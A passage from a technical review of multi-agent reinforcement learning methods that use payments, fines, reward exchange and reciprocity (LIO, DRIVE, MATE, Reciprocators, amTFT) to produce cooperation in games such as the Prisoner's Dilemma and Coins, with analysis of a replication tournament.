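The factor ∂J₁/∂θ₂′ measures how much the giver would gain from each change in the recipient's policy, and ∂θ₂′/∂η₁ measures how the payments changed the recipient's learning step. The second factor is simple to compute because payments add directly to the recipient's reward, so paying a little more for an action proportionally strengthens the recipient's update towards it. The giver also judges its payments after the recipient has learned from them, whereas LOLA has to forecast the recipient's step. When Yang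 and colleagues used a single episode both to train the recipient and to judge the payments, the giver's results were noisier and worse, and it overpaid.

An agent could instead treat paying as one more action, but ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching it when to pay. It credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, and a payment changes the recipient's behavior only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later.

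LIO needs the recipient's parameters and learning rule. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the recipient's policy from its moves, but the giver still needs access to the recipient's observations and rewards.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the recipient cooperates with probability p in every round, and the giver gives it a reward of x_C for cooperating and x_D for defecting. Cooperating instead of defecting then changes the recipient's reward by x_C − x_D − 1, so the recipient learns to cooperate once x_C − x_D exceeds 1. The recipient's cooperation raises the giver's reward by 2, so the giver's gradient raises x_C and lowers x_D at the same rate. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents of this kind converge to mutual cooperation.

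Their proof leaves out the cost of paying, and including it can reverse the result. Raising x_C by one unit increases p by β in the next update. That is worth 2β per round to the giver and costs it αp per round, so the payment grows only if 2β > αp. Learning steps are small, so when the giver bears the full cost (α = 1), the payment shrinks to zero unless the recipient hardly ever cooperates. This happens even though paying for cooperation would benefit the giver, because the giver counts the gain from only one update. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when α was too large, with the cost term driving payments to zero at the start of training. They found that values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well.

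### What LIO achieved, and at whose expense

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents came close to the best joint reward, −2 per round. When a LIO agent played a naive learner, the joint reward ended near −3, because the LIO agent defected and paid the learner to cooperate. Before payments, that outcome gives the LIO agent 0 and the learner −3. If the LIO agent gave up 1.5 of its own reward to the learner, each would end with −1.5, which is better than the −2 each gets from mutual defection. But Yang and colleagues set α to zero in this game, so payments did not reduce the giver's reward. The experiment shows that LIO can work out which behaviour to reward, but does not test whether it would still do so if payments reduced the giver's reward by a realistic amount.

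The Escape Room game requires a division of labour. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best joint return is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents when two must pull the lever. LIO agents came close to both figures. Naive learners ended with negative joint returns. Naive learners and LOLA agents that had an added "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs. Payments carried a cost here, with α set to 1, but the giver learned from the cost at a tenth of the rate at which it learned from the benefit.

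In a version of the game where only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever, a LIO agent paid a naive learner to pull the lever and earned close to the maximum. The learner's own average reward, including the payments, was below zero, although it could have earned zero by staying where it was. Yang and colleagues explain that the early payments had already made the learner more likely to pull the lever. By the time the payments fell below the penalty of 1 for pulling it, the learner was exploring too little to change back.

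In Cleanup, apples worth 1 each grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and an agent has to leave the apples to clean it. Two LIO agents specialised: one cleaned, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. They collected far more than learners without payments, which cleaned the river and then competed for apples, and they came close to the return of agents trained centrally on the joint reward. In this experiment α was 0.0001, so giving away a reward of 1 counted as a cost of 0.0001. After 40,000 episodes the apple picker also paid for cleaning attempts that missed the waste, probably because its partner no longer missed, so training didn't correct the error.

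Even when α is above zero, the cost enters only the incentive function's objective, not the reward that trains the giver's policy. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the policy does not decide the payments. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and its reviewers praised the method, but one wanted a systematic study of the cost of giving and another asked what the currency of such rewards might be in the real world.

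### Gifts and fines as ordinary actions

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) put ten Q-learning agents in Harvest, a game where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent could knock others out for 25 steps with a beam, or give away a reward of 1, split among the agents in front of it. In one version, the gift came out of the giver's own reward. In two others, it came out of a separate budget, which was either fixed at 40 per episode or grew by 1 for every two apples collected.

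Agents without gifts and agents with either kind of gift budget kept the apples depleted from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. Agents whose gifts were deducted from their own reward had only a brief dip and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the rest.

However, this is weak evidence that gifts led to restraint. All the versions performed about equally well in the end. The agents that gave up their own reward to make gifts also began knocking each other out earlier, and agents without gifts eventually protect the apples in the same way, by keeping the number of pickers down.

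*Emergent Prosociality in Multiagent Games through Gifting* proves that zero-sum gifting, where the giver loses what the recipient gains, creates no new equilibria in which each player sticks to one action. Gifts can make a risky cooperative choice safer during training, which helps when mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

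Fines raise a different problem. If punishing lowers the punisher's own reward, each agent would rather leave it to others. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) avoids this by giving the fine to the punisher. Each agent chooses its own move and names a move it wants to penalise. If its co-player makes that move, the co-player pays the agent a fixed sum. Q-learners with this option learned full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma after about 500 rounds, and a fine of 2 worked best. In a public goods game, where contributions benefit everyone equally, more than 90% of agents cooperated in populations of up to 128.

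But paying punishers gives them a reason to fine anyone, including cooperators. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 when both cooperate. If both also fine defection, either one can switch to fining cooperation and collect 1 + 2 = 3, so this is not an equilibrium. The same problem appeared in the public goods game with 64 agents. By the end, about 50 agents cooperated and fined defectors, about 10 cooperated and fined cooperators, and about 4 defected and fined cooperators. Fining cooperation was much more profitable with so few defectors left, yet most agents did not switch. Schmid and colleagues suggest that learning may have settled because the agents had almost stopped exploring.

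Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, saw a worse outcome in Coins when they tested an older method that rewards agents for punishing. Both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. In the paper's own method, punishing reduces the punisher's reward, but a built-in formula determines when it punishes, so the agent never has to choose to take that loss.

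### An outside planner

If no agent wants to pay for incentives, a planner outside the game can provide them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planner that watches two naive learners and gives each a reward or a fine of up to 3. The planner tries to maximise social welfare, the sum of the players' game rewards. It adjusts its incentives by differentiating through each player's predicted learning step, as LOLA does.

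The players learned for 4,000 episodes with the planner, then for another 4,000 without it. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, Baumann and colleagues used Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is each player's best choice if the other cooperates, but it earns less than defecting if the other defects. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
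|---|---|---|---|
| Without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more episodes without it | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation continued in Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there. In the other two games, at least one player gains by returning to defection. The Chicken results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

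The collapse in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence about repeated play between more capable agents. Each player had a single adjustable number, its probability of cooperating, so it could not respond to what the other had done and could not have played tit-for-tat even if it had every reason to.

The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once defection had become rare. Because it then imposed few fines, its total outlay per round approached zero even though it stayed on. Sustaining cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma required a standing threat, backed by an occasional payment.

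Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 91.4% when the planner could only move reward from one player to the other, and to 61.3% when it had to estimate values from sampled play.

### How large a payment has to be

A payment changes behaviour only if it outweighs what the recipient gains by defecting. As before, R and P are the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and T and S go to a lone defector and a lone cooperator. If an agent gets an extra x whenever it cooperates, it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when R + x > T, and with a defector when S + x > P. Cooperation is therefore the better choice in both cases only if

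x > T − R and x > P − S.

A fine of x for defection gives the same conditions. With the payoffs used here, T − R and P − S both equal 1. If x is more than T − R but less than P − S, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, and the game turns into a Stag Hunt.

Tang and colleagues tested such a threshold in a public goods game with five players. Each player can contribute 1 to a pot, which is tripled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a defector by δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In the experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost to the punisher tested, up to 1.4. Fines of 0.2 did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less. A fine just above the threshold may therefore be too weak for learning to succeed.

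MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a fixed payment of this kind. Agents exchange tokens worth x in a request and a reply. Two cooperators each gain 2x. When one agent defects on the other, the victim gains x and the defector loses x. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and against a defector if S + x ≥ P. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) combines these conditions into x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the threshold is 1, the token value that MATE's designers chose.

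Suppose that every reward in the game changes from u to cu + b, with c above zero. The shift b cancels out of every gap, but c multiplies them all. The players face the same dilemma in different units, while the token keeps its old value. With x = 1, cooperating is no longer the better choice against a defector once c exceeds 1, or against a cooperator once c exceeds 3. LIO learns its payments but has a similar weakness, because it caps them. With a cap of 3, it cannot cover the gaps in this game once c exceeds 3. If the rewards shrink instead, a fixed payment can outweigh them.

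Many learning algorithms rescale an agent's returns to a standard mean and spread before each update. Altmann and colleagues point out in an extended abstract of the same work that this does not help, because the rescaling applies to game rewards and incentives together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### DRIVE: exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues' solution is to take the size of the incentive from the rewards themselves. In their method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), agents go through a short exchange after every step:

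1. **Request.** Each agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected, by computing u + γV(next) − V(now). Here u is its reward and V is its own estimate of its return. If the result is zero or more, it sends u to its neighbours.
2. **Reply.** A neighbour that receives a request subtracts it from its own average reward in the current batch of episodes, and sends back the difference.
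3. **Shaped reward.** Each agent trains on its reward, minus the reply it sent, plus the reply it received. With several neighbours, only the lowest reply in each direction counts.

Suppose one agent keeps defecting while its co-player keeps cooperating, earning 0 and −3 respectively. The defector is doing well and sends a request of 0, while the cooperator is doing badly and sends none. The cooperator's average reward is −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The two agents' payoffs are then swapped, because the defector's shaped reward is 0 + (−3) = −3 and the cooperator's is −3 − (−3) = 0.

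The equation in the extended abstract has its signs reversed and would give the defector 3 and the cooperator −6, although the worked example beside it describes the swap correctly. The full paper's equation gives the swap.

When both agents cooperate or both defect, their rewards match their averages and the replies are zero. In steady play the agents therefore train on these payoffs:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
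|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Agent defects | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the co-player does. Swapping T and S makes cooperating better in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because R > S and T > P. An agent facing a cooperator now gets R for cooperating and S for defecting, and an agent facing a defector gets T for cooperating and P for defecting.

Under DRIVE, an agent that sends a request and receives none trains on u₁ + (ū₂ − u₁) = ū₂. Its own reward, u₁, cancels out, leaving its co-player's average reward, ū₂. In steady play the same holds for the agent that replies, so each agent in effect trains on what its co-player earned. Cooperating gives the co-player 2, so it raises the agent's own training reward by 2.

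Under DRIVE's formula, an agent that defects once after a long run of mutual cooperation trains on a reward of about −1, the same as if it had cooperated, because its co-player's average is still about −1. The penalty grows only as repeated defection pulls that average down. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one lucky or unlucky step would not cause a large transfer.

Replies are differences between rewards, so multiplying every reward by c multiplies the replies by c, and adding b to every reward leaves the replies unchanged. Cooperation therefore stays the better choice. This result covers changes that apply equally to all agents. It concerns only incentives, and Altmann and colleagues say it does not guarantee that learning converges.

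The experiments tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. Each method ran 20 times for 4,000 batches of ten episodes. With constant rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. The two did best in Coins with two agents, DRIVE was slightly ahead with four, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest.

They then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise to five times the original scale, an exponential decay towards zero, a rise in steps from ten times the original scale, and a fading oscillation. The first three barely affected DRIVE. Under the oscillation, its cooperation dipped whenever the scale came close to zero, because the dilemma disappears along with the rewards, and then recovered. MATE's cooperation held up only in Harvest under the steady rise, and elsewhere it sometimes fell below that of naive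 learners. LIO's cooperation stayed steady in four-agent Coins but declined in the other games.

### Whether a self-interested agent would take part

One objection to all of these methods is that they assume what they set out to explain. Agents defect in a social dilemma because defecting earns them more reward, so it is unclear why the same agents would pay others to cooperate, accept a fine or follow a protocol that takes away their gains.

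LIO gives a reasonable explanation of why a self-interested agent would pay a co-player. The payment changes what the co-player learns, and if the resulting cooperation is worth 2 to the payer, the payer gains at any price between 1 and 2. The same long-run motive makes reciprocity worthwhile. The experiments support this explanation only weakly, because they made payments free or heavily discounted their cost.

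It is harder to explain why an agent would accept these payments and fines. In these methods, a payment or fine is a number that the recipient's training algorithm adds to its reward, and whoever trains the recipient could leave it out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their recipients cannot refuse an incentive. The learner that kept pulling the lever at a loss would have done better to ignore the payments. Chelărescu (2021) warns in *Deception in Social Learning* that an agent that lets others alter its reward has to trust their judgement, and may adopt policies against its own interest without detecting the manipulation. Chelărescu adds that most of this research tests populations of identical or very similar agents, which have no reason to distrust each other in this way.

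DRIVE depends the most on agents choosing to follow the protocol, because a defector has to report its own success. Against a cooperator that follows the protocol, an agent that also follows it gets −1 for cooperating and −3 for defecting. If the agent defects without sending a request, it keeps its payoff of 0, so this is its best choice and the original dilemma returns.

Altmann and colleagues list this case and argue that a silent agent gives up the benefits of the exchange and gains no lasting advantage. But in their own two-player payoffs, the agent keeps everything it took. They also concede that no scheme relying on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector sends its request.

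An agent can also gain by lying in its reply. Its shaped reward rises by the loss it reports, so a cooperator that falsely replies −10 to another cooperator gains 10 and lowers the other's reward. Altmann and colleagues describe false replies as a limitation that could undermine cooperation.

These objections are much weaker when someone controls the payment channel. The operator of an online marketplace can record what each program does, move real money between accounts and exclude programs that refuse to pay. Using real money also resolves the reviewer's question about currency, since the programs' owners already want it. The operator provides the enforcement that the agents lack, much as Baumann and colleagues' planner does. Without an operator, an agent can still help or harm its co-player through the game itself, and the co-player cannot opt out of those effects.

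## What Reciprocators achieved, and what a replication found

A Reciprocator keeps an influence balance for its co-player, a running total of the help and harm it has received from the co-player minus the help and harm it has given. It trains on its game reward plus a bonus, the reciprocal reward, for helping the co-player when the balance is positive and harming it when the balance is negative. Zhou and colleagues originally found that Reciprocators cooperated with every kind of learner they met in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and with each other in Coins. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues confirmed part of this, but in their tournament every co-player earned more than the Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the gap probably arose because the tournament gave Reciprocators little time to influence a very fast learner.

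### The Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients

Zhou and colleagues began with the version in which each agent has five probabilities of cooperating and can compute its gradients exactly. They used the payoffs from the first section (−1, −3, 0 and −2) and ran each experiment eight times. The agents they tested included naive learners, LOLA, M-FOS and M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy in advance and then follows the ordinary gradient. The table shows how a Reciprocator and a naive learner did with the same co-players. The second number in each cell is the co-player's average reward.

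| Co-player | Reciprocator, co-player | Naive learner, co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03, −1.06 | −1.98, −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05, −1.08 | −1.52, −1.30 |
| M-MAML | −1.05, −1.13 | −1.28, −1.25 |
| M-FOS | −1.06, −0.98 | −1.88, −0.65 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06, −1.06 | −1.06, −1.03 |

Two naive learners playing each other earned −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator replaced one of them, it earned −1.03 and the remaining naive learner earned −1.06, both close to the −1 of full cooperation. Zhou and colleagues call an outcome cooperative if both agents earn more than −1.25 and their rewards differ by no more than 0.10. The Reciprocator reached such an outcome with all five co-players, including a copy of itself. No other method did so with more than three.

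M-FOS still scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator, −0.98 to −1.06. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.65 and the learner scored −1.88, an advantage of 1.23 compared with 0.08 against the Reciprocator.

But this M-FOS was weaker than the original. Lu and colleagues trained theirs on learning runs of 100 steps instead of 16, and it earned −0.51 against a naive learner. A fully trained M-FOS might therefore take more from a Reciprocator than this one did.

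M-FOS earned more than any other method against every co-player, so an agent that cared only about game reward and had the resources for the training would choose M-FOS. The benefit of reciprocating over naive learning depends on the co-player. Against a naive learner, a Reciprocator earned 0.95 more than a second naive learner would have. Against a Reciprocator, a naive learner and a second Reciprocator each earned −1.06, because one Reciprocator is enough to bring the pair to cooperation.

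### Cooperation that comes and goes

Zhou and colleagues then trained the agents on sampled play with PPO, using 2,048 parallel games of 32 rounds for each update. A Reciprocator again led a naive learner to cooperate, but the Reciprocator's own cooperation kept rising and falling.

This happens because the agent measures help by comparing the effect of each of the co-player's actions with the effect of the co-player's average behaviour. In this game, cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 2 compared with defecting. Leaving aside later rounds, one act of cooperation therefore counts as 1 if the naive learner cooperates half the time, but only 0.1 if it cooperates 95% of the time.

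As the naive learner becomes reliably cooperative, the reciprocal reward for returning its cooperation shrinks. The game reward then outweighs it, and the Reciprocator begins to defect as a naive learner would. These defections harm the naive learner, which makes the reciprocal reward negative. The naive learner also defects more often, so its actions become harder to predict and again have more weight in the reciprocal reward. Both changes push the Reciprocator back towards cooperation, and the cycle restarts.

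So cooperation in this setting returns repeatedly but is not strictly stable under training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a Reciprocator still maximises its reward within single episodes, although the benefits of influencing its co-player come over many episodes. They also set the weight of the bonus by hand, which may strike a poor balance between influencing the co-player and earning immediate reward, and they propose adjusting it during training in future versions.

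### The naive learner in Coins

In Coins, a Reciprocator and a naive learner trained together from scratch in 32-step episodes. Over eight runs, the naive learner came to prefer its own coins, collecting them in the same proportion as it did against M-FOS, and both agents earned positive rewards. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment, 61.7% of the coins the naive learner picked up were its own, compared with the 50% expected from indiscriminate collection.

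Zhou and colleagues report that this took 32,000 steps, compared with 512,000 for M-FOS. Those figures must count the steps of a single game, because 2,048 games ran in parallel, and one 32-step episode played in all of them already takes 65,536 steps. A Reciprocator therefore trained on about 65.5 million steps in total, which is a lot, though much less than M-FOS needs.

The naive learner reached a similar share with a Reciprocator and with M-FOS. With the Reciprocator, it kept collecting coins at a near-optimal pace but changed which ones it took, while with M-FOS it collected far fewer coins overall.

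Khan and colleagues had already described this problem. Late in training, a shaping agent has played the game many times, while each new co-player starts untrained. The shaper can take every coin before the co-player reaches it, which leaves the co-player little to learn from. M-FOS then suppresses its co-player's learning instead of steering it.

A learner's percentage of own coins can rise even when it collects fewer of them. Suppose a learner picks up ten coins per episode, five of them its own. If a faster rival leaves it with three of its own coins and two of the rival's, its share rises from 50% to 60%. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the co-player can still learn against a naive learner that has finished training. A Reciprocator has no such head start, because it also begins untrained.

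### Two Reciprocators in Coins

Two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins and earned an average reward of about 8 per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a reward of about 2 for LOLA with a fitted model of its co-player, a figure they take from Foerster and colleagues.

Foerster and colleagues put one coin on the board at a time, while the Reciprocators' board had two, which gives agents more to collect, so the results are not directly comparable. The LOLA version also matters. If a fraction q of the coins goes to their owners, the pair's joint reward per coin is 1 − 2(1 − q), or 2q − 1. With a fitted model, LOLA's q is about 0.6 and the joint reward is 0.2 per coin; with access to the co-player's true parameters, q is about 0.8 and the reward is 0.6. At the same pace of collection, LOLA with true parameters would therefore earn about three times as much as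 the fitted version. The fitted version is still the fairer comparison, since a Reciprocator does not use its co-player's parameters either.

Khan and colleagues' doubts about Coins as a test apply here too, because an agent can often tell from the board what the players have just done. If both agents and a coin occupy the same square, one of the agents has almost certainly just gone for a coin that wasn't its own. An agent can therefore punish defection without remembering anything, so success in Coins does not show that it needs an influence balance, which is meant for repaying help and harm after a longer delay.

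### Whether the bonus removes the dilemma

When both agents are Reciprocators, each trains on the game's rewards plus a bonus for helping a partner that has helped it. A large enough bonus would make cooperation the better choice outright. The result would then show only that agents cooperate when cooperation earns them more reward, as they do under DRIVE once it has swapped the payoffs.

Zhou and colleagues raised this concern themselves, so they recorded the reciprocal reward that two Reciprocators received in each episode of Coins. It soon fell to a negligible fraction of their total reward, so for most of training the agents were learning almost entirely from the game's own rewards.

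This answers only part of the objection. The bonus was largest early on, when the pair was settling into a pattern of play, and a temporary bonus can determine which pattern they reach. A small bonus can also help sustain cooperation. The planner of Baumann and colleagues gave out almost nothing once its players cooperated, yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma their cooperation collapsed when the planner was removed. Similarly, a Reciprocator receives almost no bonus while its co-player behaves predictably, but a sudden defection would bring the bonus back. A better test would switch the bonus off once both agents cooperate and then keep training them. Zhou and colleagues report no such test.

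The objection does not apply to the results with naive learners. A naive learner receives no bonus, so it faces exactly the dilemma in the payoff table, and its move from defection to cooperation must come from how the Reciprocator treats it. The Reciprocator's own game reward also rose, from the −1.98 of a naive learner to −1.03. A designer who cared only about game reward would therefore have had a reason to add the bonus.

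### The printed formula and the released code

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the Reciprocator, among other methods, and wrote down the conditions for passing in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator had to shape a naive learner in at least five of eight runs. An implementation of the formula printed in the Reciprocator paper did so in none of the runs, but the code that Zhou and colleagues released did so in all eight.

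The effect is therefore reproducible, but a reader who implemented the method from the paper would not have found it. Lee and colleagues used the released code in their tournament but did not identify which of its differences from the formula mattered. The explanation of the effect is less certain than the effect itself, because the effect may partly depend on something in the code that the formula omits.

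The check in Coins was less clear. To pass, the naive learner had to pick up its own coins at least 52% of the time in three of four runs, and at least 56% of the time on average. It reached 52% in all four runs, with the average of 61.7% given above. But Lee and colleagues also ran two controls in which both agents were naive learners, and these should have stayed at or below 52%. One reached 47.3% and the other 53.1%. Because one control exceeded 52%, they called the check uninformative.

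That verdict is sensible for a pass-or-fail test, but the result still favours the Reciprocator, whose average was 8.6 points above the higher control. With only two controls, nearly six points apart, it is hard to say how much of that difference is chance.

### The tournament

In the tournament's matrix games, each pair of methods played lifetimes of 50 matches of 20 rounds each. A method's score is its average reward per round across all co-players except copies of itself. The Prisoner's Dilemma used the same payoffs as the DUOS experiments: 5, 3, 1 and 0.

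The last column of the table gives results from a separate comparison in which each method played a copy of itself. Lee and colleagues rescaled those results so that the best tournament entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Game | Reciprocator's score | Rank | Best score by another method | Self-play (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.64 | 7th of 9 | 2.18 (DUOS) | 0.62 |
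| Chicken | 1.56 | 1st of 7 | 1.53 (naive learner) | 0.80 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.76 | 7th of 7 | 3.67 (M-FOS) | 0.00 |
| Coins (per step) | −0.56 | 5th of 5 | 0.33 (SHAPER) | 0.95 |

Only four learners played all five games, the fifth of which was Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. On the same scale of 0 to 1, DUOS averaged 0.815, SHAPER 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and the naive learner 0.391. The Reciprocator did not play Matching Pennies, so it has no overall rank. By average score, adding the reciprocal reward made a naive learner worse. Over the four games the Reciprocator played, it averaged 0.29 and the naive learner averaged 0.49. Without Coins, where the format put Reciprocators at a disadvantage, the averages are 0.39 and 0.55.

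In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator earned less than each of its eight co-players. The table includes M-FOS-H, a version of M-FOS that sees only the moves of the last match, and COALA-PG, another shaper that acts on its own history. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG because no code was available. The last column shows what a naive learner earned against the same co-player.

| Co-player | Reciprocator earned | Co-player earned | Naive learner earned |
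|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.08 | 1.93 | – |
| M-FOS | 1.55 | 2.61 | 1.08 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.58 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| SHAPER | 1.83 | 2.39 | 1.57 |
| COALA-PG | 1.55 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| LOLA (fitted model) | 2.47 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| POLA (fitted model) | 1.24 | 2.28 | 1.26 |
| DUOS | 1.82 | 2.53 | 0.90 |

An agent can earn less than a co-player and still do well, because the score is based on total reward rather than the margin. DUOS came first in this game although six of its eight co-players earned more than it did. Lee and colleagues compare this with Axelrod's tournaments, which tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. The Reciprocator also earned less than co-players, but its problem was that its own rewards were low.

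The pairing with the naive learner is the most informative because the original experiment had its clearest success there. The Reciprocator earned 1.08 and the naive learner 1.93, which implies that both players defected in about two-thirds of the rounds. Since a lone cooperator earns 5 less than the other player in that round, the rewards also imply that the Reciprocator cooperated more often than the naive learner, by 17 percentage points. The naive learner gained from the pairing, but the Reciprocator earned about what it would have earned as a second naive learner.

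### Chicken, Stag Hunt and self-play

Yielding probably explains the Reciprocator's first place in Chicken better than reciprocity does. In this version, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4, and if neither does, both get 0. M-FOS and SHAPER nearly always went straight. The Reciprocator mostly yielded to them and scored 0.82 against each, while DUOS did not yield, crashed, and scored 0.11 and 0.07. The naive learner also yielded and came second.

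The ranking therefore depends on how many aggressive drivers take part. Before Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to this game, the Reciprocator came third with 1.70, behind DUOS with 1.81 and LOLA with 1.78. DUOS was using the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken learned to yield, which raised its score to about 2.11. But M-FOS's lead over DUOS in their matches also grew, from 0.2 to 2.9 per round, so an agent can score well in Chicken and still be easy to exploit.

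Stag Hunt should have been the easiest of these games, since cooperation is already an equilibrium there. M-FOS, SHAPER, LOLA and POLA earned between 3.5 and 4 in nearly all their matches with one another, close to the maximum of 4. Against a Reciprocator, both sides earned only about 3. Reciprocators also had the lowest self-play score of any method except naive learners, which scored only 0.10. Lee and colleagues do not explain the result. One possibility is that early, random failures to cooperate lead the agents to retaliate against each other, which keeps them in the worse equilibrium.

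The Reciprocator did best in self-play, where it averaged 0.595 over the four games, second to DUOS among the five methods that played all of them. Its 0.62 in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to about 2.2 per round, well above the roughly 1.1 that two naive learners earned but short of the 3 for full cooperation. Its 0.95 in Coins looks high only because two copies of SHAPER did so badly. That score corresponds to a reward of about zero per step, which is what agents that collect coins indiscriminately get, whereas two Reciprocators earned about 0.25 per step in the original experiment.

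### Why the two sets of results differ

The simplest case is Coins, where the Reciprocator came last in the replication by Lee and colleagues. They note that in the original paper the effect on a naive learner appears after about 25 episodes. Their lifetimes lasted only 16 episodes, each half as long as those in the original. The result therefore doesn't show what a Reciprocator does once its influence has had time to work, and they flag it for this reason.

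In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the main difference is probably how fast the naive learner learns. When Zhou and colleagues used sampled play, both agents learned by PPO, which limits how far a policy can move in one update. In the tournament, only the Reciprocator used PPO. The naive learner knew its co-player's policy and followed the exact gradient with a step size of 25, compared with 1 to 10 for the naive learners in DUOS's training. It can therefore settle on defection within a few matches, before the Reciprocator has learned to make cooperation worthwhile. A lifetime has only 50 updates, so the early matches also weigh heavily in the average.

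Matches were also shorter, at 20 rounds instead of 32, so a Reciprocator had less time to reciprocate its co-player's actions. The temptation to defect was stronger too, because a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 under the tournament's payoffs and 1 under the original ones. This raises the discount factor that tit-for-tat needs to sustain cooperation from 1/2 to 2/3, still far below the 0.96 the learners used.

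Cooperation was possible under these conditions. LOLA also started untrained and played the same fast learner for the same 50 matches, and the two came close to full cooperation, with LOLA earning 2.90 and the naive learner 2.60. LOLA had the advantage that it had access to the learner's payoffs and correctly assumed its learning rule, so it could calculate how to change the learner's next learning step. A Reciprocator has to discover by trial and error which actions earn its bonus, which seems too slow against a co-player that learns this fast.

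The Reciprocator had an advantage over the other entrants. Before each update, it played 2,048 unscored practice matches against its co-player's current policy, which amounted to about two million practice rounds over a lifetime of 1,000 scored ones. It also received its co-player's payoffs. DUOS, by comparison, learned from the 20 scored rounds of each match.

The practice matches used by Lee and colleagues correspond to the 2,048 parallel games per update in the original experiments, so they were not an added advantage. Both sets of results therefore assume that an agent can play thousands of games against a co-player whose policy stays fixed. Two programs that meet once in a market or on a road could not do this, and neither paper shows that a Reciprocator can learn from a single stream of play.

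### How exploitable a Reciprocator is

The original experiment suggests that even a strong exploiter gains very little from a Reciprocator, while in the tournament every co-player earned more than the Reciprocator did. Both results are consistent with Reciprocators being partly protected from exploitation. M-FOS earned 3.88 per round against a naive learner and 2.61 against a Reciprocator. The figures were 3.53 and 2.39 for SHAPER, 3.75 and 2.28 for POLA, and 3.96 and 2.53 for DUOS. These four methods earned the most against naive learners, and each earned between 1.1 and 1.5 less per round against a Reciprocator. The Reciprocator also earned more than a naive learner did against M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS.

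The Reciprocator earned less than a naive learner against M-FOS-H, COALA-PG and LOLA, and about the same against POLA, so the bonus gives no general protection against exploitation. But it never earned less than the 1 per round that mutual defection yields, while the naive learner fell to 0.90 against DUOS. The Reciprocator's co-players mostly acted like extortioners, taking the larger part of a gain that both shared.

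These figures are for Reciprocators that were still learning, and 50 updates may have been too few for their retaliation to become reliable. With more training, they might have given away less. But the tournament's M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, and an exploiter that had trained against Reciprocators could well take more from them.

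## Switching between a cooperative and a punishing policy

A Reciprocator has to learn by trial and error which actions earn its bonus, and that takes thousands of games. Another approach is to give the agent two policies, one that cooperates and one that makes defection unprofitable, plus a rule for switching between them. The agent can then respond to a defection within the same game, without learning anything new. But the rule has to detect defection in games where no action is labelled "defect", and set how long the punishment lasts.

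### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich built approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) from the cooperative and selfish policies they had trained for Coins. An amTFT agent starts with the cooperative policy and measures defection by how much the co-player gains from it:

1. The agent compares each of the co-player's actions with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in its place.
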